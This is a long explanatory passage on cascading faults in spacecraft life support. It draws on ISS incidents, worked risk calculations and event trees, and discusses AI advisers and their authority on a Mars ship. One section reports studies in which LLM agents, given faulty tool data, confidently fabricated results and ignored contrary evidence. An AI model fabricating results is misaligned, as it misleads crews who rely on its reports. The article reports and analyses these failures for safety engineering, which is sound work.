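Engineers cannot deliberately let a fault spread through the station to see where it stops, because people are breathing its air. Brown and Smith give this as one reason NASA cannot learn everything it needs to know about reliability from the station. The agency is building a ground version at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama that matches the station's combined equipment as closely as possible. Engineers can break the ground version on purpose, but it won't reproduce everything, because water and gas separate by themselves on Earth but need spinning machinery to do so in orbit.

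NASA is connecting more of the equipment in orbit. In September 2022 it moved the oxygen generator into the laboratory module, where it is meant to work directly with a new type of scrubber and the upgraded Sabatier reactor. Running these machines together should reveal problems that tests of single machines would miss, but only those that happen to arise.

Purdue University's Resilient Extra-Terrestrial Habitats institute, which NASA funds, uses computer models to simulate habitats in which structure, power, temperature control and life support affect one another. At each small time step, such a model updates the cabin air and the contents of every tank, checks whether each machine still has the power, cooling and supplies it needs, and slows or stops any that don't.

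A very small example shows why the links matter. Assume that the scrubber removes a fixed share of the carbon dioxide in the air that passes through it, and that the cabin has settled at 3.5 mmHg. The change in carbon dioxide is then:

change per day = 17.6 − 5.0 × (carbon dioxide in mmHg)

If a power shortage halves the fan's airflow, the 5.0 becomes 2.5, and carbon dioxide rises to about 6 mmHg in 12 hours and levels off at 7. With a quarter of the airflow, it levels off at 14. If the fan stops, carbon dioxide keeps rising and passes 20 mmHg within a day. A crew short of power might therefore do well to run the scrubber slowly instead of switching it off.

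That result depends on the assumption about the scrubber. A real scrubber alternates between beds that absorb carbon dioxide and beds that it heats to drive the gas out. Less power might also mean less heating, in which case the beds would fill up and the carbon dioxide would keep rising. Engineers could test this by running a scrubber at low power on the ground.

Checking a whole-ship model is harder because the station provides years of data on normal running and single breakdowns, but few cases of a fault passing through several machines. Controllers and backups have stopped most of those faults early. A model could match all the station's records and still be wrong about the later steps of a cascade, and a model of a Mars ship has no flight data to be compared with yet. *International Space Station (ISS) Environmental Control and Life Support (ECLS) System Overview*, a review of events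 from 2010 to 2014, found that some of the station's problems had taken years to develop. A test lasting a few months would miss faults like those, and a simulation would include them only if its designers already knew the cause.

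## How false alarms and automatic responses widen a fault

A fault can also spread through a ship without a leak or a stopped pump. If a wrong reading enters data that several programs share, one of them can register a hazard and start safing, an automatic response that puts equipment into a state meant to be safe, often by switching it off or isolating it. The crew then has to manage without equipment that was working. The resulting changes in temperature, pressure and airflow can set off more alarms or appear to confirm the first one. A mistaken command can do similar damage, because machinery carries it out just as it would a correct one. The International Space Station had a false reading of this kind in 2015 and a mistaken command in 2021.

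### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

Ammonia carries the station's waste heat to the radiators outside. NASA describes the grade it uses as fatal even in small quantities, so the cooling loops inside the cabin contain water instead. Heat passes from the water to the ammonia in ten heat exchangers outside the pressurised hull. If one cracked, ammonia could enter the water loop and then the cabin air.

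The warning sign is a sudden rise in a loop's accumulator, a tank that takes up changes in the volume of the water. Ammonia is the only fluid that could get in and cause one. At about 4 a.m. Eastern time on 14 January 2015, the accumulator level in one of the Node 2 module's loops appeared to jump by 15 points to 55 percent. NASA's records and Harding (2015), in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*, which draws on engineers' notes, describe what followed:

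1. The station's software raised a toxic-atmosphere alarm, turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules.
2. Two seconds after the alarm, three circuit cards failed a self-test in the data unit that reported the loop's readings. Controllers could no longer see the accumulator level.
3. The crew put on breathing masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia, and closed the hatch. They found no ammonia in the air there.
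4. Controllers shut down the water loop and an external ammonia loop, and vented nitrogen to lower the ammonia's pressure. With less cooling available, they had to switch off equipment in Node 2, Node 3 and the European and Japanese laboratories.
5. Cabin pressure seemed steady, so the crew went back briefly and again found no ammonia. Then the pressure rose, and they retreated a second time.

The controllers' own response raised the pressure, and they at first took the rise as confirmation of a leak. Harding attributes the rise to the stopped ventilation, and possibly also to the equipment shutdowns and the breathing masks.

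Other signs of a leak were missing. A large leak should have pushed the accumulator quickly to 100 percent and then burst the loop, with a sudden jump in cabin pressure. An air monitor in the Japanese laboratory could have measured ammonia while the crew was away, but nobody had plugged it in, and the crew could no longer reach it behind the closed hatch.

Controllers restarted the water loop to check its pressures, although it kept getting warmer because they had bypassed its heat exchanger. They also switched the data unit off and on again. The readings came back, and the accumulator level was normal. In its *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015), NASA blamed a false reading from the data unit. SpaceNews reported that Michael Suffredini, the agency's station manager, thought a card inside the unit had probably failed.

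The crew returned in masks and found clean air. NASA's book says they had been out for nine hours, while The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015) reports that the hatch reopened about 11 hours after the alarm. According to the book, nobody had anticipated the failure, and engineers had not considered it credible.

Restarting the ammonia loop took at least another day. Some of the ammonia had turned to gas, and controllers had to keep cold liquid from reaching a heat exchanger and freezing it. Ice can crack a heat exchanger, so a careless restart could have caused a real leak like the one the alarm had falsely indicated.

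### Why the crew was right to leave

In the first minutes, the crew had an alarm for a lethal gas and no way to check it, because the card failure had also cut off the accumulator reading. Clean air samples could not rule out a leak either, because, according to Harding, ammonia from a slow leak might take up to a day to reach measurable levels in the cabin.

A crew should isolate itself if the chance of a leak, multiplied by the harm of staying during one, is greater than the harm of leaving. If breathing ammonia would be 10,000 times as bad as losing a day's work, it is worth leaving whenever the chance of a leak is above one in 10,000. The crew could also reverse the decision by opening the hatch. The retreat was quick because astronauts had rehearsed it. SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015) reproduced a post from that day in which Chris Hadfield, a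 former station commander, wrote that he had lost count of the practice runs.

Controllers also had good reason to shut down the cooling, because lower ammonia pressure would have limited a real leak. But the shutdown affected four modules and took more than a day to undo. A response that is hard to reverse should require stronger evidence than one the crew can undo in minutes, unless waiting would be dangerous.

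A Mars crew would need somewhere to retreat to. In a small section with no scrubber, carbon dioxide could reach a harmful level within six hours, and the crew in 2015 stayed out of the area they had evacuated for at least nine hours. The shelter would therefore need its own way to remove carbon dioxide.

### How many false alarms to accept

Engineers can set an alarm to react to faint signs of a leak or only to strong ones. An alarm that reacts to faint signs misses fewer leaks but goes off more often for nothing. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular alarm is real:

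P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)

Suppose that a ship has a one in 100,000 chance of an ammonia leak on any day. The alarm catches 99 percent of leaks and goes off falsely on one day in 1,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Then:

0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about one leak alarm in 100 is real. The table compares this setting with two others over 32 months, during which the chance of a leak is about 1 percent.

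| Setting | False alarm rate | Leaks caught | False alarms in 32 months | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of missing a leak during the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 day in 100 | 99.9% | About 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middle | 1 day in 1,000 | 99% | About 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Strict | 1 day in 10,000 | 90% | About 0.1 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,000 |

The sensitive setting would be best if false alarms were harmless. But suppose each one shuts down the cooling system, with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal failure during the shutdown or restart. Ten false alarms would then add a risk of about one in 1,000, a hundred times the risk from missed leaks at that setting. Assuming a missed leak is fatal, the total risk is about one in 1,000 at either the sensitive or the strict setting, and about one in 5,000 at the middle setting. Designers can make the alarm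 more sensitive if its first response is mild, such as stopping the fans and telling the crew to put on masks. Even then, a crew that had responded to nine false alarms might move more slowly at the tenth alarm.

A second, independent sign can quickly settle whether a leak is real. Suppose that, soon after an alarm, cabin pressure rises in 99 percent of real leaks and in only 1 percent of false alarms. At the middle setting, a rise in pressure would increase the chance of a real leak from 1 percent to about 50 percent, and steady pressure would reduce it to about one in 10,000.

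In 2015 the response to the alarm had changed the pressure reading, so the reading was not independent evidence of a leak. If stopping the fans raises the pressure in half of all false alarms, a rise should increase the chance of a leak only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A crew or program that overlooked this effect would be far too confident that the leak was real. Diagnostic software therefore needs a record of every recent command and an estimate of each one's effect on the readings.

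### Nauka's thrusters in July 2021

Russia's Nauka laboratory docked with the International Space Station at 9:29 a.m. Eastern time on 29 July 2021. At 12:45 p.m. controllers noticed that Nauka's thrusters were firing and turning the station, according to NASA's *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021).

The next day, Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, published an explanation from Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment. He blamed a "short-term software failure", which meant "a direct command was mistakenly implemented" to fire Nauka's engines as if it were leaving the station (SpacePolicyOnline, *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude*, 2021). *Russia blames software glitch after space station briefly thrown out of control* (Osborn and Marrow, 2021) reported that a lapse in human attention might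 also have been to blame.

Thrusters on the Zvezda module pushed back against Nauka. NASA flight director Zebulon Scoville called this a "force fight" and wrote that Nauka had the advantage because of its leverage. Controllers then switched to the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship, which had more force and better leverage. They could not immediately command Nauka to stop because it had just docked and could not yet receive commands through the station, and its next pass over a Russian ground station was about 70 minutes away.

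Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 20 minutes, and Zvezda's thrusters then restored the station's orientation, according to Odyssey, a contractor with two engineers on duty in mission control that day. So the firing ended before the ground could command it. The station had no control of its orientation for about 47 minutes, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (2021), and contact with the ground dropped out twice for a few minutes.

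NASA first said the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but days later corrected the figure to about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. That averages 11 degrees a minute over 47 minutes. NASA said the crew was never in danger. Scoville, who had never before had to declare a spacecraft emergency, wrote of being happy to see the solar arrays and radiators still attached. Solovyov said in a statement that Zvezda's engines had quickly countered the problem, which is hard to reconcile with 47 minutes of rotation and with Odyssey's account.

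Zvezda's thrusters responded appropriately to the station's rotation but could not remove its cause. On the way to Mars, a similar error in propulsion software could turn a spacecraft's solar panels away from the Sun and its antenna away from Earth. Life support could then run short of power just as the crew lost contact with the ground.

### One system that reads every sensor

The software that responded to the ammonia alarm had data on only a small part of the station. On a Mars ship, one AI system might read all the sensors and command several subsystems. Nobody has flown such a system, so the station's two emergencies can only suggest how it might behave.

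An AI monitoring system could have helped during the 2015 ammonia alarm, when controllers needed several hours to interpret the evidence. A real leak should raise the amount of fluid in the water loop and lower it in the ammonia loop, and the system could have compared the two at once. It could also have detected that the data unit reporting the jump in fluid had begun to fail two seconds after the alarm, and that the pressure rose only after the fans had stopped. In 2021 such a system might have quickly detected that two sets of thrusters were opposing each other, but it could not have switched off the faulty ones because it had no command link to Nauka.

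An AI that controls every subsystem could spread one wrong conclusion to all of them. If it mistakenly detected an ammonia leak, it could stop the ventilation, shut down a cooling loop, cut power to the equipment and send the crew to a shelter. It might then treat the resulting changes as further evidence of a leak. Separate monitors could reveal the error only if they used the original measurements instead of the AI's conclusion.

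Suppose five subsystems have separate monitors, and each monitor wrongly shuts down its equipment on one day in 1,000. The crew can expect five wrong shutdowns in 1,000 days, nearly always one at a time. If the monitors' errors are independent, two would occur on the same day only about once in 100,000 days. Suppose instead that one AI system runs all five subsystems and makes one mistake in 1,000 days that affects them all. The average number of wrong shutdowns is the same, but the crew loses all five machines at once. Stored oxygen, water and spare cooling capacity that would cover the loss of any one machine might not cover the loss of all five. In practice, few mistakes would reach every subsystem, but nobody could tell how many did from the total number of errors.

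### Errors that pass between AI agents

Designers could divide the work among several AI agents, such as one each for air, power and cooling. This offers little protection against a false reading that they all receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with teams of agents that answered questions by combining facts from several documents. They built the teams from three Qwen models and organised them in six ways, including voting and debate. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same factual error in their shared input, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

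A team can often outvote or correct one misled member, but agents that all start from the same false premise may have no way to correct it. An agent could still notice that a reading looks wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often this happens in 1,920 trials with six models. In most trials, a software tool malfunctioned partway through. Agents recognised a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20 to 60 percent. The false accumulator reading in 2015, a jump from 40 to 55 percent, would fall in that range. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

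The agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials in which Kraishan had introduced no fault, although the test environments produced some genuine errors of their own. Taken at face value, these rates make an agent's report weak evidence of a wrong value. If one reading in 100 is wrong, a report raises the chance that a reading is wrong from 1 percent to only about 2 percent (0.588 × 0.01 / (0.588 × 0.01 + 0.268 × 0.99)). The agent would need a separate measurement to identify wrong readings much more reliably.

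AI agents sometimes fill gaps with invented results. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6 and 26 percent of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, and the share reached 38 percent for some faults that returned incomplete data. The agent had usually accepted the faulty data when it first saw them. Having a second model check the work against the tools' actual output reduced fabrication. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams with a verification step contained errors better than agents working independently.

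A false belief can also outlast the bad reading that caused it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes how an agent that stores a false fact in its memory keeps retrieving it for later answers. Filtering facts by relevance and recency does not help, because the false fact can be as relevant and recent as the true one. On a ship, restarting a faulty data unit might therefore not be enough. If an agent had already recorded "ammonia leak in Node 2", somebody would have to find that entry and every plan based on it.

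In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88 percent of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In the rest, the fault was usually in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An AI model annotated the runs. Because all of them had failed, the study does not show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed.

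*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 trials in which two or three models in turn revised an answer on a topic such as photosynthesis or black holes. From one model to the next, 54.6 percent of the tracked false claims were corrected or became weaker, and 7.3 percent became worse. The revisions also removed some true statements, and factual accuracy in the three-model chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

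These results are compatible with the larger losses Yu and colleagues measured. A model can use its training to correct another model's mistake about photosynthesis, but that training can't include how full a particular tank is today. A ship's agents would therefore depend much more on the data they share.

None of these experiments used spacecraft equipment, and most of the tasks involved text, so the percentages should not be applied to a Mars ship. A ship's agents could check readings against physical laws, which a team answering trivia cannot do. They would also work for years instead of minutes, so they would have more time both to discover a false belief and to build on it. The difference between shared and private errors does not depend on the subject of the questions, so it is more likely to hold on a ship than the exact size of that difference.

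Engineers could test this by replaying recorded station data with one false reading, sending that reading first to every agent and then to only one, and counting how many healthy machines each team switched off. In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) ran an AI prototype through a simulated Mars-transit alarm based on the 2015 alarm. They used synthetic data and did not measure whether the prototype improved diagnosis.

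## A cooling failure on the way to Mars, worked through

On 11 December 2013, a faulty valve let too much cold ammonia into one of the International Space Station's two external cooling loops, and the station lost half of its external cooling. The valve's signal showed the wrong position. NASA researchers have since worked out how the same failure might unfold on a ship bound for Mars. Their scenario lets us follow a shared error, a loss of practice and a spreading fault through a single emergency.

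### The valve in loop A

Each of the two loops, A and B, has a flow control valve that keeps the ammonia at around 4°C by mixing cold ammonia from the radiators with warmer ammonia that has bypassed them. According to NASA's book on the station, loop A's valve failed to close soon after 8 a.m. Houston time. The loop became too cold, so software shut down its pump, which left about half of the equipment in the American segment at risk of overheating.

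Controllers moved some critical equipment to loop B and restarted loop A's pump within the hour. But the ammonia was around −32°C, too cold to send through the heat exchangers that cool the water loops inside the station. Loop B could not handle all the cooling alone. *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 12 December 2013* (Boucher, 2013) reported that by the next day controllers had switched off half of the electrical loads in three modules. The American oxygen generator was also off, so the station relied on the Russian one. Until the repair, a failure in loop B would have ended all external cooling.

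Controllers spent hours stepping the valve through its range, five degrees at a time. They also warmed the loop with heaters and used another valve to restrict the flow from the radiators. That valve normally only opens or closes fully, so they cut its power while it was partway through moving. The loop warmed up, but a large temperature swing shut it down again.

The faulty valve was inside a 354-kilogram pump module mounted outside the station. A spare was available, but spacewalks were unusually risky at the time because an astronaut had nearly drowned in July when water leaked into his helmet, and engineers had not yet found the root cause. On the ground, an astronaut hung in a harness to test how hard the stiff ammonia lines would be to connect at different pressures. Another team used a training pool to check that a spacewalker with a leaking helmet could reach the airlock in time.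 Rick Mastracchio and Mike Hopkins replaced the module in two spacewalks, on 21 and 24 December, which took almost 13 hours in total. Koichi Wakata operated the robotic arm and two cosmonauts helped, so five of the six people aboard took part.

### The danger that every team missed

During the first days, the heat exchanger on Europe's Columbus laboratory came close to freezing, and nobody noticed. NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study* explains how it happened. Software had automatically sent the ammonia around the heat exchanger through a bypass line. Controllers then stopped the flow of water through the heat exchanger, believing this was correct. But very cold ammonia was still passing through the bypass line, and the heat exchanger's heaters were off. The standing water cooled to below 0°C. If it had frozen and cracked the heat exchanger, high-pressure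 ammonia could have entered the cabin.

Mission control had separate desks for monitoring the water loops, the ammonia and Columbus's own cooling loops. No sensor measured the temperature in the core of the heat exchanger. The thermal models were not good enough to predict what a long flow of cold ammonia would do, and the procedure was wrong. Brian Derkowski, who led the investigation, said of the engineering, operations and safety teams, "We were all there and we all missed it." According to NASA's book, a thermal analysis raised the concern only as the first spacewalk approached, about a week after the valve failed.

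According to the case study, redundancy also kept the crew out of danger throughout. That may be true of losing one loop, but it is hard to reconcile with the near-freeze. Dozens of specialists at separate desks held the same wrong belief, so replacing an AI adviser with people would not remove shared errors.

### Four people and 30 alarms

Parisi and colleagues moved the timeline of the 2013 failure to a ship in transit to Mars, with a crew of four and a 20-minute communication delay. The crew would face more than 30 alarms from several systems in the first 30 minutes. If the delay is 20 minutes in each direction, Earth's earliest possible reply would arrive ten minutes after that. Meanwhile, the crew would have to do several jobs at once:

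1. Work out from the alarms that a cooling pump has stopped.
2. Check the temperature of every machine on the loop, and decide which ones to switch off.
3. Begin the procedure to restart the pump almost immediately.
4. Notice that the loop is still too cold, and trace the problem to the valve.

Equipment overheats while the pump is off, but turning it on could let ammonia at −32°C freeze a heat exchanger and cause a leak. In this version, the valve has jammed open even though the crew has commanded a full bypass. If the astronauts believed the command had worked, they would think the loop was safe while it circulated dangerously cold ammonia.

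Parisi and colleagues judge that a wrong step at any of these points could lead to the loss of the crew or the mission. In their timeline of the first two hours, which they call optimistic, the crew gets every step right. The scenario is a planning exercise and provides no data on how often a real crew would succeed.

The crew would still have to replace the pump module. With two astronauts outside and a third operating a robotic arm, only one would be left to run the rest of the ship. A Mars ship might be designed differently, perhaps with the valve somewhere easier to reach.

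### Adding an AI adviser

The rest of this section is a thought experiment. It assumes that the ship carries an AI adviser that can read all the measurements and recommend actions but cannot command the equipment.

The adviser could help immediately by tracing the 30 alarms to one stopped pump and listing which machines would overheat first. It could also bring up the valve's manufacturing records and past behaviour. Its most valuable contribution might be a simple calculation that does not depend on the valve's own signal. If s is the share of the ammonia that comes from the radiators, then:

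loop temperature = s × radiator temperature + (1 − s) × bypass temperature

Suppose the radiators deliver ammonia at −40°C and the bypass line delivers it at 10°C (both figures are invented). At the normal loop temperature of 4°C, 12 percent of the flow comes from the radiators. At −32°C, 84 percent does. If the valve were at full bypass, as its signal shows, none of the flow would come from the radiators and the loop would be at 10°C. The valve therefore cannot be at full bypass unless the temperature reading is wrong.

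An adviser could also get this backwards. It might trust the valve's signal and decide that the temperature sensor had failed. The station has had false readings before, so the explanation would sound plausible. The error could then spread:

1. The adviser reports that the valve is at full bypass, and recommends restarting the pump and sending ammonia through the heat exchangers again.
2. A second adviser receives the first one's summary, or relies on the same valve signal, and agrees.
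3. The crew has not traced a cooling fault by hand for a year and takes the agreement as confirmation.
4. Cold ammonia freezes the water in a heat exchanger, which cracks and lets ammonia into the water loop and then the cabin.
5. The crew shuts down that water loop, which stops an air conditioner and, in turn, the carbon dioxide scrubber.

Existing training may make the third step more likely. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, notes that NASA now encourages crews to follow the ground's procedures exactly. That is sensible when 80 specialists support the procedure, but astronauts who kept the habit when the instructions came from software would be slow to question them. The paper concludes from interviews with astronauts and flight controllers that future crews will need a far deeper understanding of how the ship's systems affect each other.

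The second step is easier to prevent. The prototype that Lopez-Francos and colleagues built for the 2015 ammonia alarm stores each piece of evidence with its source, time and quality, and does not treat the conversation as a record of the ship's condition. A second adviser that started from that evidence could repeat the mixing calculation itself. But if it also tended to distrust the temperature sensor, it could still make the same mistake.

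### An event tree with illustrative numbers

An event tree divides an emergency into branching steps and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose the first adviser misdiagnoses 5 percent of urgent anomalies. In those cases, the second adviser gives the same wrong diagnosis 5 percent of the time if its errors are independent of the first's, or 60 percent if they are strongly correlated. When both are wrong, a practised crew misses the error 20 percent of the time and an unpractised crew 60 percent.

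| Advisers' errors | Crew | Working | Uncorrected error, per anomaly | At least one in a mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Practised | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Independent | Unpractised | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| Correlated | Practised | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Correlated | Unpractised | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.8% | 7.8% |

The last column assumes 4.5 urgent anomalies in 32 months, the number expected at the station's average rate. In an earlier count, McTigue and colleagues found only 18 anomalies that needed urgent diagnosis between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. At that rate, the worst case would fall from 7.8 percent to 4.7 percent.

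The risk per anomaly is 36 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. Correlated errors multiply it by 12, and lost practice by 3. With only one adviser, the risk would be 1 percent for a practised crew and 3 percent for an unpractised one, so even a strongly correlated second adviser prevents some errors in this tree.

That benefit could disappear if agreement between the advisers reassures the crew. Suppose an unpractised crew misses 60 percent of errors with one adviser, but 90 percent when two advisers agree. The correlated pair then produces an uncorrected error in 2.7 percent of anomalies, only slightly below the 3 percent for one adviser.

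The tree also assumes that the crew always chooses correctly when the advisers disagree. If both are wrong equally often, they disagree in 9.5 percent of anomalies when their errors are independent and in 4 percent when they are correlated. Let b be the chance that both are wrong, m the chance that the crew misses an error that nothing contradicts, and d the chance that it picks the wrong side in a disagreement. Then:

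one adviser: 0.05 × m

two advisers: b × m + 2 × (0.05 − b) × d

The two are equal when d is half of m, for any b. A practised crew that misses 20 percent of errors must therefore settle more than 90 percent of disagreements correctly to gain from a second adviser. For an unpractised crew, the threshold is 70 percent. A crew that could only guess would be safer with one adviser. Independent advisers also disagree more often, so the crew has to rely on its own knowledge more often.

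### How far the fault spreads

In the cooling scenario, the chance that an uncorrected error kills someone depends on whether the other loop can support the air equipment, how much oxygen and water the ship has stored, and whether the crew can shelter from ammonia. Suppose an uncorrected error is fatal one time in ten on a ship with separate equipment and large buffers, and one time in two on a ship without them. The risk of death then ranges from 0.005 percent per anomaly in the best case to 0.9 percent in the worst. Over 4.5 anomalies, the worst case comes to about 4 percent. Separate equipment and large buffers would reduce that to 0.8 percent, even with the same advisers and unpractised crew.

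Buffers would also give specialists on Earth time to help. If the crew could safely wait an hour before sending ammonia back through the heat exchangers, the specialists could see the measurements and send a warning. If they caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, the 1.8 percent would fall to 0.18 percent. The Columbus close call suggests they would not catch everything.

Multiplying the branch probabilities may still understate the danger, because one wrong belief can affect several branches. Astronauts who thought the loop was safe would see no reason to switch off equipment, so they would use up their reserves faster. Errors could also cluster if the advisers had a persistent flaw, such as relying too heavily on valve signals.

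### Compared with a crew without AI

Even in the worst row, a crew without AI would have to mishandle fewer than 1.8 percent of urgent anomalies, about one in 56, to be better off than the crew with it. Few people would expect four generalists to do that well. In the laboratory test of the assistant Daphne-AT, people without it failed to resolve 46 percent of life-support faults.

But even with the assistant's help, those people failed to resolve 18 percent of the faults. A crew can have the right diagnosis and still run out of time or bungle the repair. The tree leaves out these failures, so comparing its 1.8 percent with the 46 percent overstates the AI's advantage. A fair comparison would count only wrong diagnoses for both crews.

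Suppose that a practised crew without AI misdiagnoses 10 percent of urgent anomalies. It would then have a 38 percent chance of at least one misdiagnosis during the mission, compared with 7.8 percent in the worst row. In that row, 36 percent of the first adviser's errors go uncorrected (0.6 × 0.6), so the two crews break even when:

adviser's error rate × 0.36 = 0.10

That gives an error rate of 28 percent. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how general models might compare. It reports a test of three open-weight models on ten anomalies from uncrewed systems, with a fixed list of possible decisions for each. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 80 percent of cases, Qwen3 in 60 percent and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent. Under the assumptions above, the best of these models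 would help the crew, with an uncorrected error rate of about 7 percent, and the worst would harm it, with a rate of about 18 percent.

Newer models are much more capable, and ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but the pattern of mistakes is still relevant. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong, so it gave almost no indication of when they were wrong. Llama and Qwen both made the same wrong choice about a drifting clock, each with 0.92 confidence. de Curtò and colleagues recommend majority voting among models, but the majority was wrong about the clock.

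The adviser might also be unavailable. In a cooling failure, the crew might have to switch off the processor that runs it. Suppose an unpractised crew working alone misdiagnoses 40 percent of anomalies, because it has relied on the adviser for so long. If the adviser is missing in a fraction f of anomalies, the break-even point against the practised crew is:

(1 − f) × 1.8% + f × 40% = 10%

The solution is about 21 percent, so the adviser could be unavailable in about one anomaly in five before the crew would have done better without it. If the practised crew misdiagnosed only 3 percent of anomalies, the limit would be about one in 32. Cooling and power faults are among the emergencies most likely to disable the adviser, so its availability during emergencies matters more than its average availability over the whole voyage.

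### Inputs that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a crew and an AI adviser on a long mission. The closest evidence comes from studies of other people or other machines, or from much shorter tests.

| Input | Value used | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser is wrong | 5% | 20 to 50% for three models on ten uncrewed anomalies |
| Second adviser repeats the error | 5% or 60% | Correlated errors on exam questions, forecasts and small programs |
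| Practised crew misses the error | 20% | None for astronauts |
| Unpractised crew misses the error | 60% | Students followed wrong advice about 65% of the time |
| Crew without AI misdiagnoses | 10% | 46% of faults unresolved by people in a laboratory |
| Uncorrected error is fatal | 10% or 50% | None |

Engineers could measure the advisers' error rates fairly easily, because they could run both on simulated faults without a crew. In 1,000 faults, an adviser with a 5 percent error rate would make about 50 mistakes. Those 50 would be enough to tell whether the second adviser repeated 5 percent or 60 percent of them, though only for the kinds of fault in the simulator.

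The crew's miss rate would be much harder to measure. Researchers could give each crew the jammed valve and an adviser that misdiagnosed it, then compare crews that had kept practising with those that had not. If the true miss rates were 20 and 60 percent, they would need about 23 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, the Daphne-AT project tested eight crews in NASA's HERA habitat, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

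## How much authority to give AI and how crews can take over

The adviser in the cooling scenario could recommend actions but could not command any equipment. Engineers could also build an AI system that operates life support, either after an astronaut approves each action or without approval. More authority lets the system act sooner and protect a crew that cannot respond, but it also leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake before it affects the air.

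### From advice to independent action

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes three positions for people in a control system. With a human "in the loop", the system does nothing until a person approves. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can redirect it. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. An AI adviser with no connection to the equipment has less authority than any of these systems.

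| Authority | If the AI is wrong | If the crew is slow | If the crew is incapacitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing happens unless the crew follows the advice | The fault continues | Only conventional software can respond |
| Action after approval | The crew can refuse, but may approve a plausible mistake | The fault continues until someone answers | The request goes unanswered |
| Action unless the crew stops it | The crew has to notice the mistake and reverse it | A correct action still happens in time, but a wrong one lasts longer | A correct action protects the crew, and a wrong one continues |
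| Action without the crew | The mistake continues unless a separate safeguard stops it | No difference | No difference |

A ship could use all four arrangements, because engineers can set the AI's authority separately for each action. The AI might adjust fan speeds on its own, switch scrubbers only with approval, and be unable to open a valve to space.

The choice depends largely on how long the crew can safely take to answer. If the scrubber stops, four people in a 100-cubic-metre cabin add about 0.7 mmHg of carbon dioxide an hour, so waiting an hour for approval does little harm. An air leak can be much faster. For a smooth hole of area A in a cabin of volume V, the time for oxygen to fall from its normal level to NASA's emergency limit is roughly:

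time = V / (200 × A) × ln(159 / 110)

The 200 is the approximate rate, in metres per second, at which air at 22°C escapes into a vacuum. This crew would have about 39 minutes if the hole were 1 centimetre across, and about a minute and a half if it were 5 centimetres across.

Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, focus on uncertain faults in critical systems that the crew has to start working on immediately. These are harder to handle than outright emergencies, which have well-established responses, or slow problems, which can wait for Earth. Wu and Vera considered people far better at adaptive problem-solving than any foreseeable technology. That view was reasonable in 2019 but is no longer a safe basis for deciding who should handle such faults.

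A simple comparison shows when asking for approval is worthwhile. Let e be the chance that the AI's proposed action is wrong, m the chance that the crew approves a wrong action, and L the chance that the crew answers too late. If a late response does as much harm as a wrong one, the chances of harm are:

automatic action: e

action after approval: L + (1 − L) × e × m

With the illustrative figures from the cooling scenario, e is 5 percent, and m is 20 percent for a practised crew and 60 percent for an unpractised one. Approval is then safer if the practised crew answers too late less than 4 percent of the time, or the unpractised crew less than 2 percent. Both crews could meet these limits with a failed scrubber, but neither could with a 5-centimetre hole.

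An incapacitated crew cannot approve anything, so engineers need to decide in advance what the AI may do when the crew doesn't respond. They could give it a few extra permissions if nobody answers repeated alarms throughout the ship. But the crew might be healthy and the alarm panel broken, in which case a communication fault would expand the AI's authority. Limiting the extra permissions to actions the crew can reverse would reduce the harm from that mistake.

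### What NASA's rules require

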